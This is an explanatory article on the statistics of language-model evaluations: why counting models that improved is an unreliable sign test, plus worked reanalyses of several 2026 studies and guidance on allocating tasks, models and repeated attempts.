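Many evaluations support a new prompt or scaffold by counting the models whose scores it raised, such as all five or seven out of eight. A sign test turns this count into a p-value. It uses only whether each model's average paired difference is positive or negative, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly.

### "All our models improved, so the effect is real"

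Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each of $k$ models scored higher on average with the treatment than without it.
2. If the treatment had no average effect, each model would be equally likely to score higher or lower.
3. The direction for one model would tell us nothing about the direction for another.
4. All $k$ models would then move in the same direction with probability $2\times(1/2)^k$.
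5. This probability is small.
6. Therefore the treatment probably has a real average effect.

Step 2 is roughly right even for skewed effects. In the population where one task in ten gains a lot and the true average is zero, 57% of samples of eight tasks have a positive average. The problems are in steps 3 and 5.

Step 5 fails when there are few models, because the probability in step 4 is also the smallest p-value that any sign-flip test on $k$ units can give.

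| Models | Two-sided p if all improve | Two-sided p if all but one improve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |

Even if all five models improve, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test halves the p-value to 0.031, but it is appropriate only if the evaluators chose the direction in advance and would treat harm the same way as no effect.

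If one of six models appears not to improve, the p-value rises from 0.031 to 0.22. An evaluation with one such exception needs nine models to reach the 5% level. Yet exceptions are common even when a treatment helps every model. Suppose six models each truly gain 2 points, each attempts its own set of tasks, and each estimated gain has a standard error of 3 points. Each model then has a 75% chance of appearing to improve, and all six appear to improve only 17% of the time.

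The count also gives a gain of half a point the same weight as a gain of 20 points, and a model tested on 30 tasks the same weight as one tested on 3,000. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a coding scaffold on four open-weight models. In the control, a run ends when its history fills the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The treatment shortens older tool outputs as the window fills and intervenes when the agent keeps repeating a failing command. Lewis ran both on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately small window. Each task's score was the share of the initially failing tests that the model's patch fixed.

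All four models improved, by between 6.4 and 21.1 points. The sign test across models gives a p-value of 0.125, which looks like weak evidence because the test uses only the direction of each model's change, not the results on individual tasks. However, each model's own 95% interval, from a task bootstrap, lies above zero, and for three of the models a test over the 169 tasks gives a p-value below 0.0001.

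### Models that attempt the same tasks

Step 3 fails when the models attempt the same tasks. Suppose that the average effect over the population of tasks is zero and that no model responds better than another overall. The mean effect for model $j$ is then $\bar a+\bar c_{\cdot j}$, and all the models share $\bar a$. The two parts have variances $\sigma_a^2/n$ and $\sigma_c^2/n$, so the correlation between two models' means equals the intraclass correlation, which is 0.88 in the invented table:

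$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2}=\frac{5.74}{5.74+0.75}=0.88.$$

The number of tasks cancels, so a larger benchmark would not make the models' directions any more independent.

To find how often two such models agree in sign, treat their means as normal variables. They behave like the positions of one random point in the plane, measured along two lines that meet at an angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta=\rho$. The signs differ only if the point falls in one of two wedges, each of angle $\theta$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. Therefore

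$$P(\text{same sign})=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

With $\rho=0.88$ the angle is about 28 degrees, and two models agree 85% of the time instead of 50%.

For three models, let $q$ be the probability that all agree. If they do, all three pairs agree, and otherwise exactly one pair does. The expected number of agreeing pairs is thus $3q+(1-q)=1+2q$. It is also three times the probability for a single pair, so

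$$q=\frac14+\frac{3\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

This is the orthant formula for three variables, named after the region in which all of them are positive. When the treatment has no average effect, three independent models all change in the same direction 25% of the time. With the variances in the invented table, three models do so about 77% of the time.

With more models, the calculation usually needs a computer, but it is simple when $\rho=0.5$. The shared part and each model's own noise then have the same variance. All $k$ means are positive exactly when the shared part is larger than the negative of every model's noise term. These $k+1$ quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so the shared part is the largest with probability $1/(k+1)$. All $k$ means are negative with the same probability, so the probability that they all have the same sign is $2/(k+1)$.

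| Models | All agree, independent models | All agree, $\rho=0.5$ | All agree, $\rho=0.88$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 72% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 29% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 22% | 62% |

With six models, a sign test is significant at the 5% level when all six change in the same direction. Under the invented table's variances, this happens in 66% of evaluations of a treatment with no average effect. With 20 models, 15 changing in the same direction are enough, and the false-positive rate is about 83%. The count is therefore too weak with few models and gives false positives with many.

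The picture improves if models differ in how well they respond to the treatment overall. The correlation is then

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2+n\sigma_b^2},$$

which falls as the number of tasks grows. If effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of zero, three models agree 60% of the time with eight tasks and 30% with 200, close to the 25% for independent models. Models from the same family may still respond alike, and more tasks do not remove that dependence.

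The directions are also independent under the sharp null, because if the treatment changes nothing for any model on any task, the models have no task-specific treatment effects in common. The sign test across models is then valid, but only as a test of the sharp null.

### Vote counting in research reviews

Meta-analysts have long argued about the same practice, which they call vote counting. In the conventional version, the reviewer sorts studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant, and takes the largest group as the answer. *Vote counting methods in research synthesis* (Hedges and Olkin, 1980) examines the method. In a lecture on meta-analysis, Viechtbauer (2016) cites a later result by Hedges and Olkin that, when studies have low power, vote counting can fail to find a true effect even as the number of studies grows without limit.

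If each study has a 30% chance of detecting a true effect, about 30% of the studies will be significant, however many there are. The chance that more than half are significant is about 5% with ten studies and 0.1% with 50, so the method gets worse as studies are added.

In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviews of medical trials, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by significance unacceptable. They accept counting by direction, with a sign test, when studies report too little for a better method. They warn that counting by direction does not measure the size of effects or account for the size of studies, and they want reviewers to report it next to any available effect estimates. They add that a phrase like "most studies found" is an informal vote count.

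Their chapter allows only one result per study or other independent unit. Testing several models on one set of tasks breaks this rule in much the same way as measuring several outcomes on one group of patients.

Counting significant results is just as misleading for language models. In Lewis's study, the number of tasks solved completely rose significantly for three of the four models. For the fourth, Nemotron, it rose from 16 to 25, with a p-value of 0.064. "Significant for three of four models" makes Nemotron sound like a failure, though it completely solved 56% more tasks.

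### Demšar's advice on comparing classifiers

Machine learning researchers made similar counts long before language models. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) reviewed five years of papers from a leading conference, looking at those that compared classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, on several datasets. Each year, between 4% and 16% of these papers counted how often one classifier beat another by a statistically significant margin.

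Demšar objected to counting only significant wins because it makes the comparison less reliable. If algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of a thousand datasets, but never significantly, luck could explain any single win but hardly all of them.

A sign test on all wins and losses does not assume a normal distribution, nor does it assume that a two-point gain on one dataset is comparable to a two-point gain on another. But Demšar calls it much weaker than the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which he recommends for comparing two classifiers. For more than two, he recommends Friedman's test.

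His advice does not support counting models. He compares algorithms using datasets as the units of repetition, and he requires the datasets to be independent. In a language model evaluation, datasets correspond to tasks or whole benchmarks, so someone who follows his advice would count the tasks on which the new scaffold won.

Demšar's table of critical values also needs care with small samples. It lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but the exact p-value is 0.0625. The listed value matches a normal approximation, which is poor for so few datasets. The same problem affects his worked example, where a tuned version of a classifier wins on ten datasets, loses on two and ties on two. He splits the ties evenly, because a tie supports the null hypothesis, and gets 11 wins out of 14. He calls this significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-value is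 0.057. Dropping the ties gives ten wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039, so with this few datasets the conclusion can depend on how the analyst treats two ties.

### Sign tests over tasks and repositories

A sign test over tasks avoids the main flaw of the test over models, because there are usually many tasks and they can be close to independent. It tests whether gains and losses are equally common among the tasks that changed. Unlike a sign-flip test of the average null, it does not require symmetric effects, so a few huge gains cannot invalidate it. In the invented table, three task means are positive and one is negative, which gives a p-value of 0.63.

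However, the sign test's hypothesis differs from the average null. A treatment can help slightly on most tasks, hurt performance badly on a few, and still pass the test. Lewis chose the sign test because the hypothesis fixed in advance was about the direction of the change across tasks, and reported the average scores separately to show the size of the change.

Differences may be similar for tasks from the same repository, so Lewis also averaged them within each repository and applied a sign test to the averages. The results below are for Qwen3.6, the main model in the study. The last column shows p-values uncorrected for multiple tests.

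| Benchmark and context window | Tasks better / worse / unchanged | p over tasks | p over repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, small | 42 / 6 / 121 | < 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| SWE-bench Pro, small | 84 / 13 / 219 | < 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| FeatureBench, small | 47 / 9 / 127 | < 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| FeatureBench, large | 61 / 26 / 96 | 0.0002 | 0.096 |

With a small window, the improvement holds up at both levels on all three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, only seven of the 11 repositories changed and all seven improved, so the p-value over repositories is the lowest possible for seven changes. Holm's correction across six repository-level tests raises it to 0.047.

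With a large window, the strength of the FeatureBench result depends on whether the test is over tasks or repositories. The average score rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, and the test over tasks is clearly significant, but the p-value over repositories corresponds to a split of only 13 to five. The gain is therefore good evidence about more tasks from these 22 repositories and weaker evidence about new repositories. Lewis also notes that this comparison pairs an earlier version of the treatment with a later, corrected control, so other changes could explain part of the gap.

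Counting repositories has the same weakness as counting models, since a repository with one task counts as much as one with 80. But repositories share no tasks, so it is reasonable to model chance as a separate coin toss for each one.

### Five flaw designs and fifteen blocks

Other evaluations count groups of a different kind. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, six for each of five designs. Each pair has a valid version and one made impossible by a single change, such as a load greater than the beam can carry. A model should reject the impossible version.

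Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of the 30 impossible problems, and the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven. Opus 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 in all five designs, and Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of Sonnet 5 in all five. Because five designs are too few for a two-sided test to reach significance, Yang and Wang limit the claim to these designs.

Yang and Wang then repeated the comparison about a day later. Opus 5 rejected 12 problems and Opus 4.8 rejected nine, so most of the gap had gone. The Sonnet gap held on the ten pairs available for the planned test, where Sonnet 5.5 rejected nine problems that Sonnet 5 did not, and Sonnet 5 rejected none that Sonnet 5.5 did not. They cannot tell whether the provider changed Opus 5 or whether its behaviour varies a lot between runs. Either way, the five designs all relied on the same collection of answers from the same model, so anything unusual about that collection could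 affect all five, and they do not count as separate confirmations.

*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) uses a sign test over many more groups. Sweeney edits a language model's weights to remove private facts it learned before safety training, while trying to preserve its refusals to discuss those facts. The new method preserved refusals better than a simpler edit in all 60 trials, 20 on each of three small models.

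Trials that use the same data are related, so Sweeney compared averages over blocks of trials rather than treating all 60 trials as independent. Each model's trials form five blocks of four, with different data in each block, which gives 15 blocks across the three models. The new method did better on average in all 15 blocks, for a one-sided p-value of $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003.

This calculation allows any dependence within a block but requires the blocks to be independent of each other. That is doubtful, because each model contributes five blocks, and blocks from different models may also share data. If the three models used the same five data groups, counting data groups gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031. Counting models gives 0.125, which is the relevant value for a claim about other models. Sweeney rejects a cluster bootstrap because there are too few models, and splitting each model into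 five blocks does not add models.

The result for these three models does not depend on the count, because each model's interval is far above zero. A replication with new data and a fourth model was positive in all 20 blocks. For Llama-3.2-1B, though, the advantage fell from 0.334 to 0.235, on a scale where 1 means refusing as well as a model that never learned the facts. The new value is below the original 95% interval, even though the new method did better in all 20 trials both times.

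### Where a count is useful

A count is easy to read. If all four models improved, no single model produced the whole gain, which an average would not show. Counting also works when the models' scores are not on a common scale. If each model attempts its own random sample of tasks, the directions of change are independent and the sign test across models is valid, though a t-test on the model means would use more of the data.

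An analyst can also validly test the claim that every model improved, even when the models share tasks. The null hypothesis is that at least one model did not improve. The analyst tests each model separately over tasks and accepts the claim only if every test is significant. The tests need no correction for multiple testing, because all of them must succeed. In Lewis's study, the largest of the four p-values is 0.017, for Nemotron, so the claim passes at the 5% level for tasks of this kind. It fails in the invented table, where the 95% t-intervals for all four models include zero (M1's runs from −8.3 to 33.3 points).

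### What to report instead

An evaluation should give each model's effect with an interval, along with the spread of the effects and the average after leaving out each model in turn. For the four models in Lewis's study, such a report would look like this:

| Model | Gain, in points | 95% interval | Average gain without this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 21.1 | 14.1 to 28.3 | 13.6 |
| Devstral | 19.5 | 12.0 to 26.9 | 14.1 |
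| Qwen3.8 | 14.9 | 9.9 to 20.4 | 15.7 |
| Nemotron | 6.4 | 1.4 to 11.4 | 18.5 |

The gain averages 15.5 points, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points between models. Part of this spread is noise, but the gap between Qwen3.6 and Nemotron is more than three times its standard error even if we treat the two estimates as independent. Someone choosing a scaffold for Nemotron should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the average. Counting four improvements out of four leaves out this difference.

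All the intervals depend on the same sample of tasks, and leaving out models does not show how much the result depends on those tasks. In the invented table, leaving out any one model hardly changes the average, but leaving out task T1 more than halves it. Evaluators should also leave out each task in turn, or each repository if the tasks are grouped that way.

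## Published evaluations where the methods disagree

Four studies from 2026 each analyzed at least one result in more than one way, so readers can see how much the choice of method matters. In each study, the analyses differ either because they define an observation differently or because one test gave the smallest p-value it could.

### Fourteen tasks in FIRE

Agents sometimes solve a task and then lose the solution. In one example, an agent wrote a working server and confirmed that it answered, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended, so the automatic checker found nothing running. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tried to prevent such losses with "runtime policies", which are rules in the scaffold that add a short instruction or block the next command when the agent reaches a state that preceded earlier failures.

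The main experiment ran GPT-5.6 Terra on the 14 Terminal-Bench tasks to which the policies apply, with two attempts per task in each of five conditions. One condition was a sham that interrupted the agent at the same moments as the real policies but gave only generic advice to review its work. The model succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real policies and 10 of 28 with the sham, a gain of 25.0 points. A task bootstrap gave a 95% interval from 7.1 to 46.4 points, which excludes zero, but a sign-flip test over tasks gave a p-value of 0.061, which is not significant at the 5% level.

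Agarwal and Jain publish both results and explain that the two methods answer different questions and can disagree in small, discrete samples. The difference in questions cannot explain the disagreement here. They test the sharp null, that the choice between policy and sham makes no difference on any task, while the interval is for the average effect. If the average effect is above zero, the choice must matter on at least one task, so anyone who trusts the interval should also reject the sharp null.

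The small number of changed tasks explains much more. The last column below is reconstructed from the published figures, which are consistent with a few tasks improving and none getting worse.

| Real policies compared with | Gain, in points | 95% bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p | Tasks that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sham | 25.0 | 7.1 to 46.4 | 0.061 | 5 |
| no policy | 21.4 | 7.1 to 35.7 | 0.032 | 6 |
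| a reminder to verify the result | 21.4 | 7.1 to 39.3 | 0.064 | 5 |

With five non-zero differences, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the comparison with the sham reaches it. The comparison with no policy has a smaller effect but a lower p-value, because six tasks improved instead of five. The published p-values differ slightly from the exact ones because the test drew 100,000 patterns at random instead of listing all 16,384.

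A separate experiment shows the same limit. Agarwal and Jain tested one policy, which keeps servers running, on GPT-5.6 Sol with seven tasks and three attempts at each. Successes rose from 7 to 19 out of 21, a gain of 57 percentage points. Five of the tasks improved and none got worse, so the p-value was again 0.063.

The bootstrap has the opposite weakness. If no task got worse, no resample can have a negative average, and the average is zero only if the resample misses every task that improved. For the comparison with the sham, this happens in about 0.2% of resamples, so the interval has to lie above zero. With $k$ improved tasks out of $n$, the probability is

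$$\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^n<e^{-k}.$$

When four tasks improve and none get worse, the chance that a bootstrap resample includes none of the four is below 1.9%. This is less than the 2.5% that the percentile interval cuts off at its lower end, so the interval excludes zero whatever the size of the benchmark. The sign-flip test needs six improvements with no losses to reach significance at the 5% level, so the two methods always disagree when four or five tasks improve and none get worse.

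The percentile interval is also somewhat too narrow for 14 tasks. A t-interval for the reconstructed differences runs from about 3 to 47 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. This interval still excludes zero, but it relies on the average difference being approximately normally distributed, which is doubtful when nine of the 14 differences are zero.

Agent logs provide evidence that does not depend on this choice. Each policy is meant to produce a specific behaviour, such as restarting a server so that it keeps running after the session ends. The intended behaviour occurred in 22 of 24 attempts with the real policies and 13 of 24 with the sham, so the content of the instructions probably changed what the model did.

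Neither method supports a claim about new tasks, because Agarwal and Jain wrote the policies after studying failures on the same benchmark, and the 14 tasks are the only ones in it that the policies cover. In a different run of the experiment on all 87 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra gained 6.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 14.4. On these 14 tasks, the policies probably helped this model more than a generic interruption at the same moments, by anywhere from a few points to more than 40.

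### 23,061 questions or 15 benchmarks

Both analyses in FIRE treated tasks as the units, but the two analyses in *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) differ in both their units and the averages they compute.

Asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers to some questions and only lengthens others. Xia and colleagues built a router that chooses a direct answer, an ordinary answer or step-by-step reasoning for each question. The model starts to answer with an ordinary prompt, and the router bases its choice on the model's uncertainty about the next token over the first 64 tokens. The evaluation covers 15 benchmarks with 23,061 questions in total.

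For Llama-3.2-3B, the router used 29.7% fewer tokens than always reasoning step by step, but accuracy fell from 60.20% to 58.87%. Xia and colleagues tested this loss in two ways. The first test resampled individual questions and weighted questions equally. The second flipped the signs of the 15 per-benchmark differences and weighted benchmarks equally. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with always reasoning step by step.

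| Model and method | Resampling questions | Flipping benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, router | −1.32 points, p = 0.001 | −0.88 points, p = 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, router | −3.00 points, p = 0.001 | −2.42 points, p = 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, router | −0.81 points, p = 0.001 | −0.38 points, p = 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, router with fallback | +1.93 points, p = 0.001 | +2.63 points, p = 0.11 |

The p-values in the first column are all 0.001, although the largest effect is almost four times the smallest. They come from 1,000 resamples, so 0.001 is apparently the lowest value the procedure can give.

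The two columns also weight the benchmarks differently. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, has 448 questions and makes up 1.9% of the average over questions but 6.7% of the average over benchmarks. For Llama-3.2-3B, changing the weights reduces the estimated loss by a third, which would raise the p-value even if the error stayed the same.

The last row separates the effect of the unit from the effect of the weights. In the fallback version, the model usually also produces a direct answer, and the question counts as solved if either answer is correct. Nobody could use this method in practice without knowing the correct answers, so the gain is not a real improvement. Weighting the benchmarks equally makes the gain larger, so the change of unit must be what raises the p-value from 0.001 to 0.11.

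The unit matters so much because the results vary widely between benchmarks. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, the fallback version scored 16.1 points higher on GPQA and 6.1 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It did better on nine benchmarks and worse on six. The differences have a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so with benchmarks as the unit, their average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With questions as the unit, the standard error is probably below 0.45 points, even without counting the benefit of pairing.

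For the router without the fallback, the published figures do not show how much of the change in p-value comes from each source. The analyst could isolate the effect of the unit by flipping whole benchmarks but weighting each by its number of questions, as the test in FDE-Bench does with scenario families.

The two published analyses are valid for different claims. Resampling questions suits a claim about new questions like those in the 15 benchmarks, in roughly the same proportions, while flipping benchmarks suits a claim about other benchmarks, if the 15 are representative of them. That assumption is generous because the 15 include an easier and a harder version of the same science test (ARC) and two parts of the same logic test (ContextHub).

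For Llama-3.2-3B, the router's benchmark average was 0.88 points below that of step-by-step reasoning, with a p-value of 0.13. This implies a standard error of about 0.55 points and a 95% interval for the difference from roughly −2.1 to 0.3. Xia and colleagues describe the two methods' averages as comparable for both this model and Qwen2.5-7B, but a loss of two points remains possible for Llama-3.2-3B.

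For Llama-3.2-3B, the evidence supports a real accuracy loss of about one point on this mix of questions in exchange for 30% fewer tokens. The token saving is also clear when benchmarks are the units of analysis. On a new benchmark, the model could lose or gain accuracy.

### Three standard errors for generated Skills

Analyses of the same result can all find no significant effect but disagree about how precise the estimate is. The human-written Skills in SkillsBench raised the average pass rate by about 17 points. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) tested whether Skills written by a language model also help. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one Skill each for data cleaning, database querying, statistical analysis and reporting, and nobody edited them.

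The evaluation has 56 tasks, 14 for each kind of work, and nine model configurations. Every configuration attempted every task three times in each of five conditions, for 7,560 runs. The conditions were no Skill, the full Skill and three shortened versions of it. A configuration passes a task in a given condition if at least two of its three attempts succeeded.

The average pass rate was 68.3% without a Skill and 67.5% with the full Skill, a difference of −0.8 points. Huang analysed this difference with a mixed model, McNemar's test and a task bootstrap. The last column of the table was calculated from the published figures.

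| Method | Published result | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model with random intercepts only | −0.8 points, p = 0.497 | 1.2 points |
| McNemar's test on 504 cells | 19 helped, 23 hurt, p = 0.644 | 1.3 points |
| Task bootstrap | −3.8 to 2.0 points | 1.5 points |

The mixed model's p-value of 0.497 puts its 0.8-point estimate 0.68 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is about 1.2 points. The bootstrap interval is 5.8 points wide, and a 95% interval normally spans 3.92 standard errors, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. For McNemar's test, the standard error is √42/504, where 42 is the number of changed cells. That is about 1.3 points, close to the mixed model's. McNemar's test has a higher p-value than the mixed model because the exact version counts the observed split as one of the extreme outcomes, which matters when only 42 cells changed.

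The mixed model has no random slope for tasks, so it treats the effects of a Skill in the 504 cells as independent, as does McNemar's test. The bootstrap keeps the nine cells of each task together. The mixed model's standard error is also a little smaller because it estimates the noise from all five conditions, not just the two compared here.

The missing slopes make only a modest difference in this evaluation. The design effect, which is the ratio of the bootstrap's squared standard error to that of McNemar's test or the mixed model, is between 1.3 and 1.6, depending on which of the two is used. With nine cells per task, this implies an intraclass correlation between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.88 in the invented table. The choice of method could still have changed a conclusion, because an effect of 2.5 points would have been significant in the mixed model but not in the bootstrap.

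Counting models would have suggested that the Skills do harm, because five configurations did worse with the full Skill, one did better and three did equally well. A sign test on the six that changed gives a p-value of 0.22. The nine configurations also cover only seven base models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear with and without extended reasoning. Both Claude Sonnet 4 configurations are among the five that did worse.

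A conclusion about generated Skills in general would need to treat each Skill, rather than each task, as an observation, because all 14 tasks of one kind share a single Skill. The pass rate changed by −6.3 points for data cleaning, +2.4 for database queries, +1.6 for reporting and −0.8 for statistical analysis. With these four changes as the observations, the standard error of their mean is 2.0 points, and a t-interval runs from about −7 to +5.5. Huang notes that the results depend on four particular Skills, and that testing several Skills per kind of work would show how much they vary.

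Many tasks also left little room for change. Without a Skill, the models passed 28 tasks more than 80% of the time and 11 tasks less than 30% of the time. The differences on such tasks are mostly near zero, which narrows the interval for the average. On the 17 tasks in between, the full Skill changed the pass rate by −2.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to 5.2.

The data are therefore good evidence that these four Skills did not produce a gain close to 17 points, even on the tasks where scores could have risen, but they cannot distinguish a small benefit from a small harm. They also come from single answers to a prompt, whereas SkillsBench tested agents that could use tools.

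### Seven equal p-values in AFT-Bench

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, studied what happens when a tool fails while an agent is using it. For example, if a server carries out an agent's request but the reply is lost, sending the request again could repeat the action, while giving up could leave the work undone. Wang's benchmark, AFT-Bench, deliberately causes such failures and compares versions of a tool interface that differ in one feature, such as a way to resume an interrupted request.

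The evaluation tested Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the seven main comparisons uses matched pairs, in which the same model attempts the same task with the same failure under two versions of the interface. The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, and the p-values come from a sign-flip test with Holm's correction for the seven comparisons. Four of the comparisons appear below.

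| What the feature does | Pairs | Improvement, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| lets the agent resume after an interruption | 72 | 100 | 100 to 100 |
| prevents an action from happening twice | 72 | 56.9 | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| prevents unsafe actions when data or permissions have changed | 72 | 50.0 | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| lets the agent verify the outcome | 144 | 27.8 | 18.1 to 37.5 |

The corrected p-value is 0.0007 in all seven comparisons. The test draws 10,000 random sign patterns, so its lowest possible p-value is 1/10,001, or 0.0007 after multiplying by seven. The number of random draws sets this minimum, whereas in FIRE the number of changed tasks set it.

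Wang does not specify whether the test flips single pairs or whole tasks. A separate analysis of whether effects differ between models has only eight task clusters. If the main comparisons also have eight, flipping whole tasks allows 256 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, or 0.055 after Holm's correction, and no comparison could be significant at the 5% level. Reaching the reported p-value of 0.0007 by flipping whole tasks would take about 15 tasks, so either the main comparisons have more than eight tasks or the test flips single pairs.

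Flipping single pairs would support rejecting only the sharp null, because the results of three models on the same task may depend on each other. The intervals suggest that they do. For repeated actions, the interval implies a standard error of 9.9 points. If the better interface never did worse, 72 independent pairs would give a standard error of 5.8 points, so the actual 72 pairs would provide about as much information as 25 independent ones.

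The intervals are therefore better evidence than the p-values for a claim about new tasks of this kind, but they are too narrow if they come from only eight tasks. Correcting the standard error and using a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom widens the interval for repeated actions to roughly 32 to 82 points, which is still far above zero.

The interval from 100 to 100 has no width because every pair had the same result. If the result comes from eight tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 100%. But sampling error matters little here, because an agent that cannot resume an interrupted request has little chance of recovering it. The comparison is close to a check that the feature works as intended.

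Wang repeated the analysis without each model in turn to see whether any of the results depended on a single model. The feature for verifying outcomes improved the final reports by 35.4 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 47.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but did not improve them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average improvement is 24.0 points without Qwen, 17.7 without DeepSeek and 41.7 without GPT-5.6 Sol. All three averages are clearly positive, even though one of the three models gained nothing.

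Wang explains that GPT-5.6 Sol reported its outcomes cautiously and already avoided the mistakes that the feature is meant to prevent. With three models, a t-interval for the average effect across models runs from −34 to 90 points, so the result is almost no help in predicting the effect on a fourth model. Because the analysis has only eight task clusters, Wang uses the differences between models to help interpret the results and does not treat them as a confirmed finding.

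In these simulated failures, the ability to resume a request determined whether each of the three models recovered. Protection against repeated actions helped on average, though it helped GPT-5.6 Sol less than the other two, and verification helped only Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benchmark causes every failure deliberately, so the improvements apply only when such a failure happens, and an agent that rarely loses a reply would gain much less.

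## How many tasks, models and attempts to run

For $n$ tasks and $m$ models, the squared standard error of the average effect is $\sigma_a^2/n+\sigma_b^2/m+\sigma_c^2/(nm)$, where the three variances describe differences in the effect between tasks, between models and between individual model-task pairs. With rough estimates of these variances, an evaluator can calculate the standard error before paying for the evaluation, and can try different values of $n$ and $m$ to see whether more money would be better spent on tasks or on models.

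### More tasks or more models

The estimated variances in the invented data are 5.74 between tasks, zero between models and 0.75 between cells. A second, hypothetical scaffold has an effect that depends mostly on the model, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models and 10 between tasks. In squared successes out of ten, those variances are 4 and 1, and the cell variance is assumed to be 1 as well. The table gives the standard error in extra successes out of ten.

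| Design | Invented table | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, 4 models | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 16 tasks, 4 models | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| 8 tasks, 8 models | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Doubling the tasks is better for the invented table, and doubling the models is better for the second scaffold. With only four models, the second scaffold's standard error can't fall below 1.0, however many tasks are run.

That limit applies only to a claim about new models. If the evaluator wants to know only about these four models, the model term drops out. The second scaffold's standard error is then 0.40 with eight tasks and 0.28 with 16, so adding tasks helps. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the claim covers new models before dividing up the budget.

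For a fixed number of cells, the cell term stays the same, and the other two terms have the smallest sum when

$$\frac nm=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

For the second scaffold, this means four models for every task. With the same 32 cells, four tasks and eight models give a standard error of 0.88, compared with 1.08 for eight tasks and four models, though four tasks would be far too few to estimate that error from the data.

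Extra models help less if they are closely related to those already in the table. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models.

### What extra attempts can reduce

The cell variance has two parts. One is the effect that is specific to a model on a task, $\sigma_g^2$. The other is luck, which shrinks with the number of attempts $R$:

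$$\sigma_c^2=\sigma_g^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}.$$

Extra attempts reduce only the second part. The invented table has ten attempts per version of a cell. Even if all of the 0.75 were luck, which is the assumption most favourable to extra attempts, unlimited attempts would lower the standard error only from 0.86 to 0.85. Cutting the ten attempts to one would raise it to 0.98 and use 90% fewer runs. Using the original 640 runs for 80 tasks with one attempt each would give a standard error of 0.31.

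This comparison assumes that new tasks cost nothing, which is rarely true. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, included the cost of tasks. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. If a problem costs $c_p$ to write and check and an attempt costs $c_g$, the most precise design for a given budget has

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_p^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

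attempts per problem, where $\mu_w$ is the variance of a single attempt around the model's success rate on that problem and $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of those rates between problems. In their data the first ratio was about 0.28, so five attempts are optimal when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as an attempt. The formula exceeds one attempt when a problem costs more than about 3.5 attempts. Since attempts come in whole numbers, though, a second one pays for itself only from a cost of about seven.

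Running too many attempts does little harm. If problems were ten times cheaper than that, five attempts would give an interval only 9% wider than the best design's.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the most that repetition could achieve. Compared with one attempt, unlimited attempts reduce the variance of a model's score by a factor of $1+\mu_w/\sigma_p^2$. The median factor was 1.34 and the largest 1.71, so repetition could narrow the typical interval by 14% and no model's by more than 23%. The gain is small because a model either passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the programming problems. Miller works through a much less polarised textbook case, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which the factor is 3 and four attempts halve the variance.

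The measured factors are for a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. They could be larger at a higher temperature. Lowering the temperature to get by with fewer attempts is a bad idea. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero removes all the randomness from the answers but triples the variance between questions, which more attempts cannot reduce.

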